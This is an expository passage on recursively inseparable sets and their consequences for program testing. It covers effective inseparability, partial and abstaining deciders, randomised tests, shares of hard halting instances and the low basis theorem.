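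People sometimes summarise the theorem by saying that first-order logic and the theory of finite models are inseparable. *Recursive inseparability of classical theories of a binary predicate and non-classical logics* explains that when a set X is contained in a set Y, calling them inseparable means that X is inseparable from the complement of Y. The summary needs this convention because every valid formula is true in all finite models, so the two sets overlap and cannot be inseparable in the literal sense.

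The theorem implies that no program can list exactly the formulas that are true in all finite models. We can list the formulas that are false in some finite model, so if we could also list those true in all finite models, we could decide which kind a given formula is. The formulas true in all finite models would then be a computable separator, which the theorem rules out. First-order logic therefore has no complete proof system for validity in finite models, though it has one for validity in all models.

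The paper's own proof of the theorem uses tilings to encode an inseparable pair X and Y in formulas. It takes a Turing machine that stops in one state on members of X, stops in a second state on members of Y, and runs forever on all other numbers. After the machine stops, we treat it as repeating its last configuration. For each input n, a finite set of square tiles with marked edges describes the machine's run. Each tile represents one cell of the tape at one moment, and adjacent tiles must have matching edges. Once the corner tile is fixed, the quarter-plane can be tiled in exactly one way, and the successive rows of that tiling show the tape after each step.

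A formula can express these tiling rules: every object carries one tile and has matching neighbours to the right and above, going right and then up leads to the same objects as going up and then right, and some object carries the corner tile. The proof then uses the formula "if these rules hold, some object carries the tile that shows the machine stopping in the first state".

- If n is in X, any model that obeys the rules contains the whole tiling, including the tile for the first state. So the formula is valid.
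- If n is in Y, the machine stops in the second state. Beyond some row and column the tiling only repeats itself, so we can cut it off there and connect the last row and column back to the ones before. This gives a finite model that obeys the rules but lacks the tile for the first state. So the formula is false in a finite model.

If n is in neither set, the formula may be of any kind, because the map only needs to work in one direction.

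The paper's main extension restricts the language to a single binary relation and three variables, which may be reused within a formula, with no constants or equality sign. Even with these restrictions, the formulas that hold for every binary relation are inseparable from those that fail in some finite simple graph (points joined by undirected edges, with no edge from a point to itself). So no program lists the three-variable formulas that are true in all finite simple graphs. With only two variables, validity is decidable.

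When edges have no direction, a formula can no longer express the difference between right and left. The proof therefore numbers the columns of the grid 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 and so on, so that the neighbour on the right has the next number in the sequence, and it numbers the rows in the same way. It then replaces these labels and the tile types with extra paths of different lengths attached to each grid point. It also attaches a triangle next to each grid point to distinguish grid points from points on the extra paths. The triangles can serve as markers because every cycle within the grid itself has even length.

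### Computing the counterexample

As before, W_i is the set of inputs on which program i finishes. Two disjoint sets A and B are effectively inseparable if there is a computable function f such that, for any disjoint sets W_i and W_j where W_i contains A and W_j contains B,

f(i, j) ∉ W_i ∪ W_j.

For effectively inseparable sets A and B, the function f takes programs for any two disjoint sets, one containing A and the other containing B, and computes a number that is in neither. Effectively inseparable sets are recursively inseparable, because every number is in either a computable separator or its complement, which would leave no such number for f to compute. In Kleene's construction, f(i, j) is 2^i · 3^j.

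For K0 and K1, let p = f(i, j) be the program that, on input x, lists W_i and W_j in parallel and returns 1 if x appears in W_i and 0 if x appears in W_j. The function f is total because it only writes the program and never runs it. Suppose W_i and W_j are disjoint and contain K0 and K1 respectively. If p is in W_i, then p returns 1 on its own number, so it is in K1 and therefore in W_j. If p is in W_j, it returns 0, so it is in K0 and therefore in W_i. Both cases are impossible because W_i and W_j are disjoint, so p is in neither set and runs forever on its own number. Kuznetsov uses the same construction for machines that halt and machines that get stuck.

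We can also use f to compute, from the code of any total test, a program on which the test fails. Let W_i be the set of programs on which the test answers yes, and W_j the set on which it answers no. Then p returns 1 on its own number if the test answers yes about p, and 0 if the test answers no, so the test is wrong about p either way.

Effective inseparability also carries over from A and B to C and D when a computable function h sends A into C and B into D. Given disjoint sets W_i and W_j that contain C and D respectively, we can find programs for the sets of numbers that h sends into W_i and into W_j, apply the counterexample function for A and B to these programs, and then apply h to the result. Starting from K0 and K1, this gives a counterexample function for the programs that return 0 on input 0 and those that return 1 on input 0.

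### Every disjoint c.e. pair inside one

Cheng lists ten properties that Smullyan proved equivalent to effective inseparability for disjoint c.e. sets C and D. Three are particularly informative.

- There is a computable function that takes any two disjoint c.e. sets W_i and W_j and returns a number that is in C exactly if it is in W_i, and in D exactly if it is in W_j. If W_i is the set on which a total test answers no and W_j the set on which it answers yes, the test is wrong about this number.
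- There is a computable function g that does this only for very small sets. If W_i and W_j are both empty, g(i, j) is in neither C nor D. If W_i contains just the number g(i, j) and W_j is empty, then g(i, j) is in C. If W_j contains just that number and W_i is empty, it is in D.
- For any disjoint c.e. sets A and B, there is a total computable function h such that x is in A exactly if h(x) is in C, and x is in B exactly if h(x) is in D.

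The third property is called universality. Logicians credit the result to Albert Muchnik as well as Smullyan. Universality is easy to check for K0 and K1. Given A and B, let h(x) be the program that ignores its input, lists A and B until x appears, and returns 0 if x is in A and 1 if x is in B. If x is in neither, h(x) runs forever.

Cheng derives the third property from the second in a few lines, although the second looks much weaker. The proof uses a double form of the recursion theorem, which lets us write two programs as if each had access to the numbers of both. For each x, we write programs u and v such that W_u contains only g(u, v) if x is in A and is empty otherwise, while W_v contains only g(u, v) if x is in B and is empty otherwise. Let h(x) = g(u, v). If x is in A, then W_u contains only h(x) and W_v is empty, so h(x) is in C. By symmetry, if x is in B, then h(x) is in D. If x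 is in neither A nor B, then W_u and W_v are both empty and h(x) is in neither C nor D.

By universality, anything that separated one effectively inseparable c.e. pair would let us separate every disjoint c.e. pair. Universality also implies that C and D are each at least as hard to decide as the halting problem. If A is K and B is empty, then h reduces membership in K to membership in C, and the same argument works for D by symmetry. Kuznetsov used this to strengthen the result about action logic, showing that a procedure for deciding its theorems would let us decide every c.e. set.

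Marian Boykan Pour-El discovered another equivalent condition for theories. The provable and refutable sentences of a theory T are effectively inseparable if and only if there is a computable function Φ that, given any program listing the axioms of a consistent extension of T, returns a sentence that the extension leaves undecided. Kurahashi and Visser give a short proof that such a Φ yields a counterexample function.

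Let W_i and W_j be disjoint c.e. sets that contain the provable and the refutable sentences of T, respectively. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program k that lists the axioms of T and computes the sentence s = Φ(k). It then adds s as an axiom if s appears in W_i, or the negation of s if s appears in W_j. If s is in W_i, it is not in W_j, so T does not refute s and the extended theory is consistent. But the extended theory proves s, which is a contradiction because Φ is assumed to return an undecided sentence. If s is in W_j, the extended theory is again consistent but refutes s, which gives the same contradiction. So s is in neither set.

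The corresponding statement without computable functions is false. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht constructed a theory whose provable and refutable sentences are recursively separable, even though each of its consistent c.e. extensions leaves some sentence undecided. He also proved that if a theory's provable and refutable sentences are recursively inseparable, then for any computable sequence of its consistent extensions there is a single sentence that every extension in the sequence leaves undecided.

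### Inseparable pairs without a counterexample function

Some pairs are recursively inseparable but not effectively inseparable. One way to build such a pair starts from a construction by Joseph Shoenfield, which Cheng presents with a proof. Let A be a c.e. set that is not computable. Read each number x as a pair (u, n), and wait for u to appear as A is enumerated. If u appears at step y, run program n on x for y steps. Put x into C if the program has finished by then, and into B otherwise. If u never appears, x goes into neither set.

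Suppose a computable set D contained B and shared no members with C. Let n be a program that finishes exactly on the members of D. We could then decide whether u is in A by checking whether x = (u, n) is in D.

- If x is not in D, program n never finishes on x. If u were in A, x would go into B and so into D. Therefore u is not in A.
- If x is in D, run program n on x until it finishes, and note the number of steps. If u were to appear on the list of A at or after that step, x would go into C, which has no member in common with D. So u is in A only if it has already appeared.

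This would decide A, which is not computable. So B and C are recursively inseparable.

Neither B nor C is harder than A, since knowing whether u is in A is enough to work out where x belongs. Friedberg and Muchnik showed in the 1950s that some non-computable c.e. sets are easier than the halting problem. If A is one of these, B and C are not effectively inseparable, because effective inseparability would make each at least as hard as the halting problem. So no computable function can produce a counterexample for each proposed separation of B and C.

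Cheng also reports that, by work of Friedberg and Yates, a mechanical procedure can turn a program for any non-computable c.e. set into programs for two disjoint c.e. sets that are inseparable but not effectively inseparable. Neither set is computable from the other. This rules out effective inseparability, because both sets in an effectively inseparable c.e. pair are as hard as the halting problem and so are computable from each other.

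Yuri Ershov found an inseparable pair that is not effectively inseparable, even though both sets are as hard as the halting problem. Whether a counterexample function exists therefore depends on how the two sets are related, not only on how hard each set is.

Shoenfield also constructed a theory in which every computable function is definable but whose provable and refutable sentences are not effectively inseparable. These two sets of sentences are still recursively inseparable, by Smullyan's 1958 theorem. Getting effective inseparability from Smullyan's condition requires a computable way to find the defining formula from programs that list a set and its complement.

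### Pairs that are always separable

Two disjoint sets A and B are separable if both of their complements are c.e. *Math 6010* sets this as an exercise, and it can be proved with another race. Given a number x, list the complements of A and B in parallel. Since A and B are disjoint, x is in at least one of the complements and must eventually appear. Answer yes if it appears first in the complement of B, and no if it appears first in the complement of A. A member of A never appears in the complement of A, so it gets a yes. Likewise, a member of B gets a no.

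At least one of the two searches always succeeds here, whereas both programs in Kleene's race could run forever. The two sets may be inseparable if only one of their complements is c.e. For example, K is inseparable from its complement because the only set that separates them is K itself, which is not computable.

This difference helps explain the first paragraph of Kleene's 1950 paper, which comes largely from a letter by Andrzej Mostowski. Mostowski had noticed that c.e. sets behave much like analytic sets, a class of sets in the theory of real numbers, and that computable sets behave much like the simpler Borel sets. Nikolai Lusin had proved that any two disjoint analytic sets can be separated by a Borel set. Kleene's C0 and C1 show that the similarity does not extend to separation, where the complements of c.e. sets behave like analytic sets instead.

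The rule for sets with c.e. complements never applies to two non-empty extensional classes, because no two such classes with c.e. complements are disjoint. Let E be a non-empty extensional class whose complement is c.e., and let a be a program in E. Suppose E did not contain the programs that never finish on any input. For each program p, let q be the program that first runs p on its own number and then behaves like a. If p is in K, then q computes the same function as a, so q is in E. If p is not in K, then q never finishes, so q is in the complement of E. Listing the complement of E would therefore let us list the programs outside K, by adding each p when its q appears, but no program can list them. So E must contain every program that never finishes on any input, and any two such classes have these programs in common.

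## What can a test achieve if it may decline to answer?

Let A and B again be the sets of programs that return 0 and 1, respectively, on input 0. No total test separates A from B. The simplest partial decider, R, runs the given program on input 0 and answers if the program returns 0 or 1. R never answers on programs outside A and B. We could easily extend it to some of these programs, for example by having it answer "no" when a program returns 2. Programs that never finish on input 0 are harder to handle, because at any moment the run looks like one that may still produce a result.

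### Why no total test extends a partial decider

The proof of inseparability constructs a program e that does the opposite of what a given test answers about e. Suppose the test is R. Then e starts by running R on e, which starts by running e on input 0, which starts by running R on e again, and so on. Neither program ever reaches a result, so e is in neither A nor B, and R makes no mistake about it.

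Any other partial decider for A and B must also run forever on the program built from it, because either answer would be wrong. Kirst and Peters prove the corresponding fact for K0 and K1, the sets of programs that return 0 and 1, respectively, when run on their own number, in *Gödel's Theorem Without Tears* (2023). They checked the proof with Coq, a proof assistant like Isabelle.

One function extends another if it gives the same output wherever the other is defined. A total computable function that extended R would separate A from B, so no such function exists. Many other partial functions do have total computable extensions. For example, a program that searches for a whole-number square root runs forever on input 10, but we can rewrite it to check first whether the input is a square and return 0 if it is not.

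The universal function U has no total computable extension either. According to *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), this remains true if we replace each output with its remainder on division by 2. A total computable extension of the resulting function, applied to pairs (x, x), would separate K0 from K1.

Kirst and Peters construct undecided sentences from programs on which a partial decider runs forever. In a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, we can search for a proof of a sentence and a proof of its negation at the same time. This search is a partial decider for the provable and the refutable sentences, and it runs forever exactly on the undecided ones. If a computable map sends K1 into the provable sentences and K0 into the refutable ones, then applying the map and running the search on the result is a partial decider for K1 and K0. We can therefore write down a number x on which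 it runs forever, and the sentence that the map assigns to x is undecided. The general form of the argument took about 200 lines of Coq.

### When a partial decider exists

For any disjoint sets A and B, a partial decider exists exactly when there are disjoint c.e. sets C and D such that C contains A and D contains B.

Suppose T is a partial decider. Let C be the set of programs on which T answers "yes", and D the set on which it answers "no". We can list both by running T on all programs in parallel. They are disjoint because T gives at most one answer on each program, and they contain A and B because T is right on both. Conversely, given any such C and D, we get a partial decider by listing both sets until the program appears in one of them.

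A and B can have a partial decider even if neither set is c.e. For example, no program can list exactly the programs that return 0 on every input, or exactly those that return 1 on every input. But R is a partial decider for these two classes, because they lie inside the c.e. sets of programs that return 0 on input 0 and 1 on input 0, respectively.

Let f and g be different computable functions. By the criterion, a partial decider for the programs that compute f and those that compute g exists exactly when neither function extends the other.

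If neither f nor g extends the other, there is an input x where f is defined and g is either undefined or has a different value. Likewise, there is an input z where g is defined and f is either undefined or has a different value. The test runs the given program on x and z in parallel. It answers "yes" if the program returns f(x) on x, and "no" if the program returns g(z) on z. A program for f can meet only the condition for "yes", and a program for g only the condition for "no".

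Now suppose g extends f, and let a and b be programs for f and g. Given any proposed partial decider T, we can write this program:

```
program e, on input y:
    run a on y and T on the code of e in parallel
    if a finishes first: return its result
    if T answers "yes" first: run b on y and return the result
```

If T never answers "yes" on e, then e computes f, and T should have answered "yes". If T does answer "yes", then e computes g, even if a finishes before T answers on some inputs, because f and g agree wherever f is defined. So T is wrong in either case. If f extends g, the same argument works with f and g exchanged, and "yes" and "no" exchanged. The extreme case is the function defined nowhere, which every function extends.

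### Watching for an action

Suppose that programs can perform some action X, such as deleting a file, and that we run each program on one fixed input. The programs that perform X form one set, and those that finish without performing it form another. Both sets are c.e., because we can run a program and watch what it does. Watching is therefore a partial decider, and it runs forever only on programs that run forever without performing X. No total test separates the two sets. We can turn each program e into a program that simulates e on its own number, performs X if the result is 0, and finishes without performing X if the result is 1. This maps K0 into the first set and K1 into the second, so a total test that separated the two sets would also separate K0 and K1.

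If we instead compare the programs that perform X with those that never perform it, no partial decider exists. Every program belongs to one of these two sets, so a partial decider would always answer, and we could use it to solve the halting problem. For any program p, we could write a program that simulates p without letting the simulation perform X, then performs X once p has halted. This program performs X exactly when p halts.

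The two comparisons differ only in how they treat programs that run forever without performing X. The first puts them in neither class, while the second requires the test to recognise them.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an asymmetry of confirmation. If an action X is forbidden, watching a program run will eventually reveal any violation, but no procedure can eventually confirm every program that complies without also confirming some that don't. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does X if it finds one. Proving that this program complies would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote.

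For some requirements, neither compliance nor violation is c.e. Pérez-Acle proves this for a confidentiality rule and a response rule. Under the confidentiality rule, a program receives a secret bit and must publish the same sequence of values whether the bit is 0 or 1. Observers ignore timing and cannot tell whether a silent run has stopped. Under the response rule, a program must eventually answer on every input. The programs in this table show why neither compliance nor violation is c.e. for these rules. Each contains a program p and simulates it.

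| Rule | What the program does | If p never finishes | If p finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | if the secret is 0, publish nothing; if it is 1, run p and then publish 1 | complies | violates |
| Confidentiality | if the secret is 0, publish 1; if it is 1, run p and then publish 1 | violates | complies |
| Response | on input n, run p for n steps; loop if p has finished by then, and answer if not | complies | violates |
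| Response | on every input, run p and then answer | violates | complies |

If we could list the programs that comply with either rule, or those that violate it, we could use the matching row to list the programs that never finish, which is impossible.

### Tests that always finish but may abstain

Allowing a total test to answer "don't know" does not get around inseparability. Imamura gives a short proof. Suppose an abstaining test answers "yes" on all of A and "no" on all of B. Replacing every "don't know" with "no" gives a total two-answer test whose answers on A and B are unchanged, so it separates them. So if A and B are recursively inseparable, no computable abstaining test can be sound and cover both sets completely.

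A test that must answer on every program in both sets can abstain only on programs outside them. A test with two answers could already give either one on those programs, so the option to abstain adds nothing.

Imamura applies the theorem to the provable and refutable sentences of theories such as Peano arithmetic. The obstacle does not arise for weaker theories that have a decision procedure, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. A program can correctly answer every question in the language of Presburger arithmetic.

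A sound test that may run forever can cover both K0 and K1. Imamura shows that no such test can cover both sets in certain other pairs. These pairs come from one level up in the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies sets by how much extra information a program would need to list or decide them. The sets at this level are those that a program could list if it could also get a correct answer to any question of the form "does program e finish on input x?". No actual program can produce all these answers, but the definition doesn't require one. Repeating the construction of K0 and K1 for programs that receive such answers gives two disjoint sets that no such program can separate.

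Suppose an ordinary test gave correct answers on both of these sets, though it might run forever elsewhere. A program with access to the halting answers could check whether the test finishes on x. If it does, the program would run the test and repeat its answer; otherwise it would answer "don't know". This program would always finish and would answer correctly on both sets, so replacing "don't know" with "no" would separate them, which is impossible.

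Imamura's result gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for a pair to have no partial decider. For example, the programs that perform X and those that never do form a pair with no partial decider, but the result does not apply to them because answers to the halting problem would be enough to separate them. The criterion about disjoint c.e. sets covers both cases.

### A program on which the test abstains

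Let A and B again be the programs that return 0 and 1 on input 0, and let T be any sound abstaining test for them. From the code of T, we can compute a program in A on which T abstains:

```
program e, on any input:
    answer = T(code of e)
    if answer is "yes": return 1
    if answer is "no": return 0
    if answer is "don't know": return 0
```

As before, "yes" and "no" would both be wrong about e. Since T is sound, T must answer "don't know". Then e returns 0, so e is in A. Changing the last line to "return 1" gives a program in B on which T also answers "don't know".

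Here e finishes, whereas the program built from a partial decider runs forever. We can therefore find out what e does by running it for long enough. For example, if T simulates each program for a million steps before stopping without an answer, e returns 0 after more than a million steps.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply the same idea to whether a program halts on every input. The simplest version of their program loops forever if the test answers that the program halts, and returns 0 otherwise. A test that is never wrong cannot answer that this program halts, so the program returns 0 and halts.

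Even a test that may run forever or use chance cannot recognise every program that always halts, if the test is never wrong. The proof uses a program G that checks records of the test's runs instead of running the test. G receives a program P and a finite text t, and checks whether t correctly records a run of the test on P that ends with the answer "P always halts". If it does not, G returns 0. If it does, G runs P on the pair (P, t) and returns something different from P's result. Because the test is never wrong, P halts whenever such a record exists, so G halts on every input. But no record t can end with the answer that G always halts, because G would then have to return something different from its own result on the pair (G, t).

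Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that if people assume a test is never wrong, they can prove the answer to a question that the test itself can never answer about G, the program built from it. The proof needs this assumption because G may run forever if the test makes mistakes. The limitation also concerns only that test and its G, since a second test can have the right answer about G built in.

### Patching the test

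Let T₀ be a sound abstaining test for A and B, and let e₀ be the program in A on which it abstains. Let T₁ answer "yes" on e₀ and agree with T₀ on everything else. T₁ is sound and covers one more program than T₀. It also always finishes, so the same construction gives a program e₁ in A on which T₁ abstains. Changing the answer on e₁ to "yes" gives T₂, and so on.

*Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) describes the same sequence for tests of halting. Valmari calls an instance "hard" for a test if the test does not answer it correctly. Every test has infinitely many hard instances, but no instance is hard for all tests. Each new test in Valmari's sequence includes the right answer for one hard instance, which someone might have to discover. For A and B, the right answer about each new program is "yes", so a computer can do the patching without help.

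We can combine all these patches into a single test. By padding, we can choose the programs so that each has a larger number than the one before. To test a program p, the combined test generates e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on until one exceeds p. It answers "yes" if p is among them, and otherwise gives the same answer as T₀. This test is computable, sound and total, and it covers every program in the sequence. But the construction works for any test with those three properties, including each patched test, so we can build another program on which the combined test abstains.

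A more useful improvement would cover a whole family of programs at once. Valmari describes a halting test that simulates a program for an enormous number of steps. It answers "yes" if the program finishes and "no" if the program returns to an earlier state, with the same values in memory, because it will then repeat forever. But a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture examines larger and larger numbers, so its state never repeats. One can add rules for some searches of this kind and for other kinds of endless computation. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), programs can loop in ever more convoluted ways, and no fixed algorithm captures them all.

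The program e that defeats a test T can be only slightly longer than T. It contains the code of T and a few extra instructions, so if T is n bits long, e is n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle proves a similar bound for rules that forbid an action. If a checkable rulebook that never permits a forbidden program can be written in n bits, it omits some permitted program of about n bits.

A test can cover all programs up to a given length if it is long enough. Valmari reports that, for a suitable way of writing programs, the smallest halting test that answers correctly on every program of up to n bits is n bits long, give or take a constant. One way to build such a test is to store the longest-running program of up to n bits that eventually finishes. The test runs the stored program and counts its steps, then runs the given program for the same number of steps. If the given program has not finished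 by then, it never will. The stored program exists for every n, but no program can compute it from n, because that would solve the halting problem.

### How large the gap must be

A test that abstains on infinitely many programs could answer on nearly all programs of any given length. Whether this is possible depends on the programming language. Valmari describes a variant of C++ in which a program runs normally only if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Every C++ program has an equivalent in this language, but almost all long programs lack the required spaces, so a test can check for them and answer "halts" when they are missing.

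Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, rule out such wasteful languages by requiring the language to be "effectively optimal", meaning that a total computable function can translate programs from any other language into it, adding at most a fixed number of bits. They consider tests that try to distinguish programs that output 0 from those that output 1, where programs take no input. They prove that for any computable test, partial or total, the share of programs on which it gives a wrong answer or no answer stays above some positive number as program length grows. A sound abstaining test never gives a wrong answer, so this is a lower bound on the share of programs on which it abstains.

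The proof constructs many programs on which a given test h fails. It defines a new language in which the program x outputs the opposite of h's answer about the translation of x. The recursion theorem allows this definition to refer to its own translation. So h is wrong or gives no answer on every translated program. Different programs have different translations, and for some constant c, each translation is at most c bits longer than the original. The translated programs therefore make up at least a fixed share of all programs, roughly one in 2^c.

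Bienvenu and colleagues also found that a halting test can sometimes do better if it may give wrong answers. For any positive share, such as one in a thousand, some test fails on at most that share of programs of length up to n, for infinitely many n. The test runs all these programs until a suitable share have finished, then answers "yes" on those and "no" on the rest. In an effectively optimal language, a test that never gives a wrong answer cannot do this. For some fixed positive share, every such test fails to answer on more than that share of programs at all sufficiently large lengths.

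A halting test that is never wrong must leave at least some fixed share of all programs unanswered. The proof uses compressible strings, meaning strings that some program less than half their length can print. Almost all strings are incompressible, but no program can list infinitely many incompressible strings without error. So a compressibility test that is never wrong can answer "incompressible" for only finitely many strings, and "compressible" for only a vanishing share of strings. For each string, one can write a program that halts exactly if the string is compressible and is at most a constant number of bits longer than the string. These programs make up a fixed share of all programs. A halting test applied to them is also a compressibility test, so if it is never wrong, it must leave almost all of them unanswered.

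Everyday languages may not be effectively optimal, but Valmari proves that for C++ programs without comments, each paired with an input, the share of pairs on which a sound abstaining test gives no answer does not shrink to zero. This share counts every possible program text equally, whereas the programs people write are a small and unusual selection.

### False alarms and missed bugs

A static analyser looks for faults in a program without running it. Suppose an analyser can establish that some programs commit a certain fault, such as dividing by zero, and that others never do, but has no answer for the rest. Many tools either print a warning or stay silent. If the analyser warns whenever it has no answer, it misses no faults but raises false alarms, whereas if it stays silent, all its warnings are correct but it misses some faults. Valmari notes that a halting test's "I don't know" can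 similarly be replaced with "yes", "no", or an endless loop.

Suppose one analyser never misses a fault and another never raises a false alarm. We can combine them into a sound abstaining test by running both on the same program. If the first gives no warning, the test answers that the program never commits the fault. If the second warns, the test answers that it does. Otherwise, it answers "don't know". Any such test must abstain on some programs, so there must be programs on which the first analyser warns and the second does not.

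The self-referential construction produces examples of both kinds of error. Let T be the combined test, and let P be a program that runs T on P's own code, commits the fault if T answers that P never does, and otherwise finishes without the fault. Since T is sound, it must answer "don't know", so P finishes without the fault and the analyser that misses nothing raises a false alarm. If P is changed to commit the fault when T answers "don't know", the analyser that never raises false alarms misses the fault.

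*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) states that no analysis of behaviour can be sound, complete and decidable for arbitrary programs, and that existing methods accept incompleteness. In program analysis, "sound" often means that a tool never misses a fault, and "complete" that it never raises a false alarm. A tool with both properties that always finished would be a total test for the fault. A developer can give up any one of the three. For example, watching a program run raises no false alarms and eventually reveals every fault that occurs on the chosen input, but it may never finish.

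## Would a randomised or more powerful test do better?

Let A and B be recursively inseparable sets of programs. No test that always finishes can give the right answer with probability above 2/3 on every program in A or B, even if it can flip a fair coin any number of times. If such a test existed, we could turn it into a deterministic total test that separates A from B.

Given a program p, the ordinary test runs T on p with every sequence of flips. It starts with the two sequences of one flip, then the four of two flips, and so on. A run that finishes after n flips has probability 1/2ⁿ. The ordinary test adds up these probabilities, separately for "yes" and "no", until the finished runs account for more than 9/10. It then gives the likelier answer. If p is in A, the runs that end in "no" have a total probability below 1/3, so those that end in "yes" have more than 9/10 − 1/3, which is over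 a half. The same argument works for B. On every other program the ordinary test also finishes, and either answer is allowed.

The self-referential construction therefore works against randomised tests too. If A contains all the programs for one function and B all the programs for another, we can write a program e that works out T's likelier answer about e and then computes the function that makes that answer wrong. T is then right about e with probability at most 2/3. This bound also applies to a test that runs the program on randomly chosen inputs, as in statistical testing of AI systems, if the test limits the length of each run.

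The fixed margin above one half is necessary if T is only required to finish with probability 1. Let A and B be the sets of programs that return 0 and 1, respectively, on input 0. Consider a test that flips a coin until it lands heads, then runs the given program on input 0 for as many steps as there were flips. If the program returns 0 or 1 in that time, the test gives the right answer; otherwise, it flips once more to choose an answer. The test finishes unless the coin lands tails forever, which has probability 0. On a program in A or B that takes s steps, it is right with probability 1/2 + 1/2ˢ, so it always does better than guessing on these programs. But for a program that takes 100 steps the advantage is 1/2¹⁰⁰, and no computable rule gives enough repetitions to make the majority answer reliable for every program in A and B.

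### Getting every answer right at once

A coin-flipping test may err on different programs in different runs. We could instead consider a program R that flips coins and writes an endless list of answers about programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ask for the probability that the whole list is a separator.

De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro, and independently Sacks, proved that if a coin-flipping program produces one particular infinite sequence with positive probability, then an ordinary program can produce it too. This alone does not rule out a randomised separator, because an inseparable c.e. pair has infinitely many separators and R needs to produce only one of them. Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, give a simple example of how much it can matter that many outputs are acceptable. No ordinary program can write out a non-computable sequence, yet a sequence of coin flips is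 non-computable with probability 1.

Chance does not help in this way with separators. Bienvenu and Porter credit Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare with the theorem that a coin-flipping program has probability zero of producing a consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms of Peano arithmetic and contains every sentence or its negation. Similarly, for any recursively inseparable pair, whether or not the two sets are c.e., a coin-flipping program has probability zero of producing a separator.

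To prove it, suppose R writes down a separator with positive probability. By a standard theorem of measure theory, there is some finite sequence of flips after which R succeeds with probability above 2/3. We build that sequence into R. Given a program p, we run the new version on all sequences of further flips until runs with a total probability of at least 2/3 have answered about p, then take the answer with the higher total probability. This process always ends, because every successful run answers about every program. If p is in A or B, wrong answers come only from unsuccessful runs, which have a total probability below 1/3, so we take the right answer. This gives a computable separator, which is impossible.

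We can restate the theorem in terms of oracles. An oracle is a set of numbers, and a program that uses it can look up whether any given number is in the set. An oracle computes a set X if some program using that oracle decides X. If we choose an oracle by flipping a coin for each number, the probability that it computes a separator of A and B is zero, because there are only countably many programs and each succeeds with probability zero. Some oracles do compute a separator, since a separator can serve as its own oracle.

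Even the first part of the list is hard to get right. Let K0 and K1 be the sets of programs that return 0 and 1, respectively, when run on their own number. For these sets, Bienvenu and Porter, following proofs by Levin and Stephan, show that the probability of getting the first n answers all right falls to zero at a computable rate as n grows. For a single program R and any k, their method gives a length L such that R's first L answers are all right with probability below 1/2ᵏ.

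The recursion theorem lets us reserve 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs among the first L and control what they return. These programs simulate R on all sequences of flips. Whenever the lists that could still be correct reach a total probability of 1/2ᵏ, we pick a reserved program that has not yet returned anything and find the likelier answer for it among those lists. The program then returns whatever makes that answer wrong. Each step eliminates lists with a total probability of at least 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, so there are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps and the reserved programs do not run out.

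The probability can fall more slowly than it would if R guessed each answer separately. Given n, a randomised program can guess how many of the first n programs return 0 or 1 when given their own number as input, run them all until that many have done so, and give arbitrary answers for the rest. If each number from 0 to n is equally likely to be its guess, it gets all n answers right with probability at least 1/(n + 1).

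### More than two possible answers

A "yes" about program e in a separator of K0 from K1 rules out that e returns 1 on its own number, and a "no" rules out 0. Chance becomes useful if we allow a wider choice of numbers to rule out. For each e, let the task be to name a number below (e + 2)² that e does not return on its own number. No total program f can do this, because f would have to name a number different from its own output when given its own number. But a random choice for each e succeeds for every e at once with probability at least

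(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

More generally, Bienvenu and Porter let the choice for the nth question range over q(n) numbers, where q is computable and grows without limit. For a suitably efficient listing of the questions, they prove that random choices succeed with positive probability exactly when the sum of 1/q(n) over all n is finite. Raising the number of choices from two to a fixed k does not help, because any solution with k choices computes a solution with two. This theorem is due to Jockusch, and *On the Effectiveness of Partition Regularity over Algebraic Structures* (2025) uses it.

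### The tree of separators

A halting oracle, which answers every question of the form "does program e finish on input x?", is enough to separate any disjoint c.e. sets A and B. To find out whether p is in A, we ask the oracle whether the program that lists A until p appears ever finishes. This decides A, which is itself a separator. A halting oracle may not be enough for pairs that are not c.e., such as those Imamura takes from one level up in the arithmetical hierarchy.

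To see whether a weaker oracle is enough to separate c.e. pairs, we can arrange all possible separators in a tree. Each node is a finite string of answers about programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, which can be extended by adding "yes" or "no". We keep a string of length n if none of its answers has proved wrong after n steps of listing A and B. A program can check this, so the tree is computable.

Suppose program 1 appears on the list of A at step 3. All four strings of length 2 may still be in the tree, but "no, no" has no extension of length 3, because by then its answer about program 1 is known to be wrong. Every wrong answer about a member of A or B is eventually detected this way, so the infinite branches are exactly the separators. If A and B are inseparable, the tree is infinite but has no computable infinite branch. According to *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic*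 (2016), Kleene showed this in 1952 for the provable and refutable sentences of theories such as Peano arithmetic.

A program that tries to follow a branch may enter a part of the tree that goes on for a very long way and then stops. With a halting oracle, we can avoid this by checking whether the part above a given node is finite. We start at the root and always move to a node with infinitely many nodes above it. This works for every infinite computable tree of yes-or-no strings, a result known as the Kreisel basis theorem.

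### The low basis theorem

Some separators are much weaker than the halting oracle. A set S is low if an ordinary halting oracle can solve the halting problem for programs that use S as an oracle. In 1972, Jockusch and Soare proved the low basis theorem, that every infinite computable tree of yes-or-no strings has a low infinite branch.

In *Limit complexities revisited*, Bienvenu, Muchnik and colleagues (2008) give a short proof, with separators as their example. They go through all pairs of an oracle program M and an input x, and for each pair they consider removing every string whose answers are enough to make M finish on x.

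- If the remaining tree is infinite, remove those strings. M then runs forever on x, whichever remaining branch it uses as its oracle.
- If the remaining tree is finite, leave the tree as it was. M then finishes on x, whichever branch it uses.

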